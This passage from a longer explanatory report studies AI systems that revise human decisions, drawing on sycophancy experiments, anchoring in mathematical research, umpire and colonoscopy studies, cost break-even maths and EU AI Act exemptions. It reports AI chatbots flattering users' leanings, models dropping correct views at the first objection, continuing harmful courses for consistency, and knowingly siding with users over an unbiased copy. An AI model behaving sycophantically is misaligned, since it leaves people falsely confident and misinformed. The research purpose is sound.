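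Even so, the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. Without a chat, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about one standard deviation apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Most of the 249 researchers who made predictions about the experiment expected the gap to widen.

A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement, since some people's first leaning was probably right. Better evidence comes from the seven tasks with a correct answer, where the ordinary chatbot reduced the average error by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the chatbot's useful information outweighing its flattery. Because this figure is an average, it doesn't show whether the chatbot prevented or caused any very bad choices.

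With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments supported people's leanings, up from 62% with the ordinary one, and the gap between choices barely narrowed. The more sycophantic chatbot also reduced errors less, though the difference was not always statistically significant, and it made people more certain of their choices. People who feel surer without being more accurate are less likely to look for mistakes.

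The experiment is reassuring about advice but less informative about human-anchored revision in which the AI makes the final decision. A person can use the information in a flattering answer and ignore the flattery, but nobody has that chance if a deferential model writes the final order itself.

### A false conjecture

A similar problem can arise when people ask an AI to improve research. Fish (2026), in *Stable Menus of Public Goods*, describes a possible case from mathematics. A planner chooses which public facilities to offer, such as parks or libraries. Each facility needs a minimum number of users to stay open, and people can demand a missing one if enough of them would prefer it to everything on offer. The question is how much larger the number needed to demand a facility must be than the number needed to keep one, to guarantee that some choice of facilities satisfies both rules.

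An unpublished manuscript from 2020 conjectured that a ratio of about 2 is always enough. Fish later joined the team, which disproved the conjecture by finding a case that needs a ratio of about 2.09.

Fish gave GPT-5.5 Pro the old manuscript and asked it to find a case that needs a higher ratio. None of its three attempts got beyond 2. When she gave it the later paper, which disproves the conjecture, all ten attempts beat 2.09 and reached about 2.3 or 2.5.

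A model that accepted the conjecture would have had little reason to keep looking for a higher ratio, but Fish says only that anchoring may explain the failure. The later paper also contains the worked example that disproves the conjecture, and all ten successful attempts built on its method, so the model may simply have had a better starting point.

Telling the model to ignore the conjecture because it was probably false didn't help. Two further attempts made no progress, and a third produced a flawed proof. Comparing many attempts with and without the conjecture in the manuscript would show more clearly whether it had held the model back.

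An AI can also anchor on its own record. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) found that many leading models continue a harmful course of action when told to stay consistent with earlier decisions.

### Keeping the model's judgment separate

One remedy is to have the model judge the case before it sees the human choice, then reconcile the two. Everett and colleagues' trial with US doctors provides good evidence for keeping the model's judgment separate. The AI's analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses far more often when the AI had already seen them.

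Getting the same model to reconcile the answers is harder. The pricing experiment with Claude shows that a model can form its own view and then abandon it at the first objection. That result may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers changed the wording as well as the timing. "Are you sure?" suggests the answer is wrong, and they didn't test a neutral request to compare two prices and explain the difference.

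Kumaran and colleagues found that a model tends to become overconfident in its earlier answer when it can see that answer, but overreacts to contradiction when the answer is hidden. Neither showing nor hiding the earlier answer reliably makes the model give the human choice the right weight.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can't accurately imagine what they would have answered without biasing information. It proposes letting a model consult a copy of itself that hasn't seen that information, and reports that this reduces sycophancy. The models' inability to imagine their unbiased answer may also be why telling GPT-5.5 Pro to ignore the conjecture didn't help, and why models in the study by Lopez and colleagues repeated clinicians' mistakes despite instructions to do their own analysis.

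This remedy doesn't remove deference completely, because models sometimes knowingly overrode the copy in the user's favour. But it records both answers, so a reviewer can see when the model changed its answer and in whose favour.

For a quantity such as trays, the model could forecast without seeing the buyer's order, so it couldn't defer to it. Separate software would then combine the two numbers using a weight estimated from past results, and a revision limit could still apply. For decisions that can't be averaged, a second person could settle disagreements, as in the procedure from *Beyond AI advice*.

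This arrangement needs a way to pass on what the buyer knows without revealing what she decided. If she writes "road closed on Thursday, so only 25 trays", the note contains both. An order form with separate boxes for facts and quantities would help, provided the system receives only the facts. She won't write down everything she knows, so her order still deserves some weight. None of these studies tested the whole arrangement, so the case for it rests on evidence about its parts.

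An easier option is to tell the model how reliable the person is. *Same Person, Different Advice* reports that telling models that a stated attitude to risk was very reliable changed their average advice by no more than 3 points, but that they did respond when told it was unreliable. Models may therefore treat what people tell them as reliable unless warned otherwise. A warning could reduce deference, but the model may still give the person's statement the wrong weight.

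Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, reducing factual sycophancy without losing useful updating remains an open goal, and doing so may not reduce other kinds of sycophancy, such as excessive praise for a user's work. Likewise, a model that no longer flatters the buyer could still copy her order.

Testers should therefore try any remedy on both correct and incorrect human choices. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, a model that ignored clinicians would have avoided the harm from misleading lists but lost the much larger average gain from expert ones.

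## When is it worth paying for a human decision first?

Even a system that gives the buyer's order exactly the right weight needs an order from her every evening, and her time costs money. Suppose each order takes $c$ dollars' worth of it. With the revision limit of 8 trays, the shop then earns an average of $88-38p-c$, where $p$ is the share of orders in which the AI makes a gross error. The AI alone earns $100-2{,}100p$, so it has the higher average if

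$$p<\frac{12+c}{2{,}062}$$

The 12 is the profit lost on a normal day because of the limit. If an order takes her a quarter of an hour and her time costs 20 dollars an hour, $c$ is 5. The break-even then rises from 0.58% to 0.82%, or about one order in 121.

If the shop cares only about averages, rearranging the formula gives $2{,}062p-12$ dollars as the most it should pay for her order. That is about 29 dollars at an error rate of 2%, about 9 dollars at 1%, and nothing at 0.5%. If each order costs 5 dollars, having her decide first would lose the shop about 16 dollars a day at an error rate of 0.07% and save it about 24 dollars a day at 2%. Two gross errors in a year would be compatible with either rate.

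### What moves the break-even

The table changes one thing at a time and keeps the basic cost of the buyer's time at 5 dollars.

| Change to the example | AI alone is better below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82% |
| Waiting for the buyer costs another 10 dollars | 1.31% |
| All profits and losses are a tenth as large | 3.0% |
| A rule corrects nine in ten gross errors before delivery | 9.9% |
| The owner counts every dollar lost as two | 0.42% |
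| The AI alone earns 120 on a normal day instead of 100 | 1.78% |
| The revision limit is 20 trays instead of 8 | 0.25% |

Waiting for a person can be expensive, for example if the supplier charges more for late orders. It can also be impossible, as when a bank has to accept or refuse a card payment within seconds. High volume matters mainly because the stakes of each decision are often small. Fifteen minutes of the buyer's time costs the same whether the order earns 80 dollars or 8, so for small decisions the AI can make mistakes fairly often and still be the better choice.

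A chain can also find out sooner how reliable the AI is. One shop would need a year of orders without a gross error to show that the error rate is below 0.82%, but a chain of 100 shops would need only four days. However, a faulty software update could affect every shop on the same evening, so 100 orders from one night are weaker evidence than 100 orders from different nights. If the update caused a gross error in every shop, the chain would lose $200,000 in a day.

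A human decision beforehand is less worth paying for when mistakes are cheap to undo. An automatic rule that holds any order above 100 trays would catch an order of 595 at almost no cost. But some corrections come too late. At Taobao, workers could take over a chat only after the customer had read the AI's replies.

Aversion to large losses has the opposite effect. For an owner who counts every dollar lost as ten, perhaps because one very bad day could close the shop, the AI alone is better only if it makes gross errors in fewer than about 1 in 1,180 orders.

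Staying near the human choice costs more as AI improves. If a new system could earn 120 dollars on a normal day by ordering 80 trays, a limit of 8 trays would give up 32 dollars a day instead of 12. The AI could then make gross errors twice as often as before and still do better alone, and a better system will probably make fewer of them. Widening the limit to 40 trays would lower the break-even error rate to about 0.26%, but a gross error could then turn the buyer's profit of 80 dollars into a loss of 70.

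The shop should also consider an anchor that costs nothing, such as its average order over the past month. A limit around that average would stop an order of 595 trays just as well. The buyer's order is worth paying for only if she knows something the average leaves out. If she hears about a problem such as a road closure once a month, and ordering less that day saves 150 dollars, her knowledge is worth an average of 5 dollars a day, the same as her time costs.

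### Umpires who expect a correction

These calculations assume that the buyer orders as carefully as she did before the shop used the AI. If she becomes careless because she expects the system to catch her mistakes, the limit will stop it from fully correcting the large ones. Suppose she types 400 instead of 40 on one evening in 100. The system can cut the order only to 320, and the shop loses about 875 dollars the next day. This would lower its average profit by nearly 10 dollars a day, about twice the cost of her time.

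In professional tennis, we can see how people decide when they know a machine may correct them. From 2006, many tournaments let players challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm according to its maker, then settled the call on a screen in front of the crowd. The officials made their first calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's tennis matches from before players could challenge calls with 589 from afterwards. Hawk-Eye recorded where the ball landed in both periods, so the researchers could check whether every initial call was correct, including those that nobody challenged.

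With review, officials were more likely to call a close ball in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

The likely reason is that reversing an "out" call is more awkward. If officials call a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the player who challenged usually wins the point. But a wrong "out" call stops the rally, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

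Officials also changed their calls within a match. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, they were more likely to call later close balls in, and the shift was 11.5 points larger than after it upheld one. This makes the explanation more convincing, because the comparison between periods has weaknesses. Tournaments didn't adopt review at random, and only seven of the 35 tournaments in the data took place before review was introduced. When Almog and colleagues looked only at events that appeared in both periods, the difference between the changes on the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and could have been due to chance.

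Overall, the officials made slightly fewer mistakes with review on balls landing within 100 mm of the line, though this could be chance. The improvement was clearest for shots during rallies, where the error rate fell by 2.3 percentage points. But for serves landing within 20 mm of the line, which are among the hardest calls, the error rate rose by 7.3 points from about 32%.

For downside risk, a change in the kind of mistakes people make matters more than a change in the number. Experienced people's decisions tend to be safe because, when in doubt, they risk the less harmful mistake. Review can weaken this habit by making some mistakes more embarrassing than others. Suppose a doctor orders a scan whenever she is unsure, and a new system flags every unnecessary scan but rarely notices a missing one. She will probably order fewer scans, and more tumours will go undetected, even if she makes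 fewer mistakes overall.

### What review is worth once people respond to it

Almog and colleagues use the tennis data to calculate how much an organisation should pay for review. The average cost of an initial mistake of type $j$ is

$$\ell_j=(1-\eta_j)\,w_j+\eta_j\,k_j$$

where $\eta_j$ is the share of such mistakes that review corrects, $w_j$ is the loss from a mistake that stands, and $k_j$ is the cost of putting a corrected one right. Replaying an interrupted rally is an example of $k_j$. In tennis, review corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls, because players didn't challenge the rest.

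| Mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" |
|---|---|---|
| First calls, without review | 5.61 | 8.28 |
| First calls, with review | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| Remaining after correction | 4.10 | 4.92 |

If all mistakes are equally bad and corrections have no downside, the benefit of review is the drop in mistakes, which is 4.86 per 100 close calls. Someone who assumed that officials would keep making the same first calls would expect a drop of only 3.68, and would underestimate the benefit by about a quarter.

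The same assumption overvalues review if a mistaken "in" call costs more than about four times as much as a mistaken "out" call. For example, suppose a mistaken "in" call costs ten times as much, and one court has 625 close calls a week and pays $50,000 a week for Hawk-Eye. Review then pays for itself only if a mistaken "out" call costs at least $435. Ignoring the officials' response would give a threshold of $386.

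These comparisons use raw numbers of mistakes, unadjusted for differences between the tournaments, so they illustrate the method better than they measure the value of Hawk-Eye. The method also applies to AI revision. Researchers often test an AI on decisions that people made without expecting correction. If people decide differently once the AI is in use, the test results may be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

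### Do people lose the skill?

People who rely on a system for a long time may become less able to decide without it, an effect researchers call deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling.

In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. In the three months before the centres introduced it, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

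A loss of skill within three months would be worrying, but the study had no control group. The season or a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have growths, there would have been fewer growths to find in the examinations done without it.

The study also doesn't show what happens after a hospital withdraws the AI, because the doctors were still using it for other patients. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested withdrawal by following 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

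| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was withdrawn, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start. The less experienced group's apparent gain of 4 points almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors, because those who usually found more polyps did a larger share of the examinations after the withdrawal.

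This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it may seem. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a lasting fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the AI. That would fit both studies, but neither measured a loss of skill and then a recovery in the same doctors.

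Other evidence suggests people can learn from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. They studied only six doctors, so ordinary differences in ability could have had a large effect on the result. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI didn't decline over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding growths improved faster, while weaker ones showed no clear change. Some of the improvement may have come from the three years of experience alone.

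Learning from corrections after the event is closer to human-anchored revision. The fall in red warnings at Penda's clinics in Kenya may be an example of such learning.

In the colonoscopy studies, by contrast, the AI marked possible growths on the screen while the doctor was still looking. A doctor who had to finish looking before seeing the AI's marks would keep practising the skill, so human-anchored revision should cause less deskilling than live assistance. People also keep practising when they and the AI judge separately, as in *Beyond AI advice*, but settling disagreements then brings the work to the equivalent of about 1.2 to 1.5 human judgments per case. At $5 a judgment, that raises the cost to between $6 and $7.50 per case.

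Human-anchored revision also makes a decline in the human's decisions easy to detect, if the organisation records each decision before the AI changes it. The shop can compare the buyer's unrevised orders with sales every few months. It should count orders that were far too large separately from those that were slightly too small, since the average could stay stable while the more expensive mistake becomes more common.

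### An exemption for improving human work

Organisations in the European Union seem to have another, legal reason to have a person decide first. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra obligations on "high-risk" systems, including many used to choose job applicants, judge whether someone can repay a loan, decide who receives public benefits or mark students' work. Article 6(3) exempts a system in these areas if it meets any one of four conditions. One of them, point (b), is that the system is intended "to improve the result of a previously completed human activity".

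As the European Commission interprets it, the exemption for AI that improves a human result covers much less than human-anchored revision. Under its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI may verify or refine the result, but may not make it materially different or change the rights, legal position or economic position of the people affected. The Commission points out that the law uses the word "improve", not "review". If an AI checks a person's decision and offers a substantially different solution, the exemption doesn't apply.

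Suppose a loan officer offers an applicant 10,000 euros and an AI system reduces the offer to 9,000. The change is well within a revision limit of one fifth, but it alters the applicant's economic position, so the system wouldn't be exempt. A system that only flagged two conflicting interest rates in the officer's letter would probably be exempt, because the draft lists flagging errors and contradictions in finished work as an example of improvement.

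A revision limit controls how far the AI can move a decision, but the exemption depends on whether the outcome changes in substance. Revisions that turn bad decisions into good ones are the main benefit of human-anchored revision, but they are also the most likely to disqualify a system from the exemption.

Point (c) of the same article is somewhat more permissive. It covers systems that detect when a decision departs from the pattern of earlier ones. The AI can't propose a new decision, but it can explain the discrepancy to a person, who may change the outcome after fully reviewing the case. In the Commission's example, a system looks for unusual results in eligibility checks officials have already completed. A flagging tool is therefore more likely to qualify than a system that rewrites decisions, although the second human review adds to the cost.

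Many useful systems can't use any of these exemptions because they perform profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, finances, health or reliability. A system that reassesses a loan applicant's ability to repay before revising the officer's decision would normally be profiling the applicant, so it would be high-risk even if its revisions never changed an outcome.

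A company also can't avoid the rules by adding a person to the process or splitting the system into parts. According to the European Commission, human involvement matters only as evidence of the AI's task, and an exempt part loses its exemption if the combined system materially influences decisions about individuals. The exemption also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk because of product safety law, such as some medical devices.

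If a system's revisions change outcomes in a high-risk area, the company should expect the full obligations whether or not a person decides first. These obligations include human oversight, so the company may already be paying someone to watch the system. Asking that person to decide first might then add little cost.

The Commission's interpretation could still change. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, a legal briefing from 20 November 2026, says that the Commission had not yet adopted the final guidelines. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year. Even the final text won't be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines, but notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

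The high-risk rules for these areas apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025; timeline updated October 2026). The EU postponed them from August 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that relies on an exemption assesses its own system, but it has to document its reasoning before selling the system, and it has to register the system. If its case depends on the word "improve", it should record how often the AI's revisions change someone's outcome, because a regulator is likely to ask.
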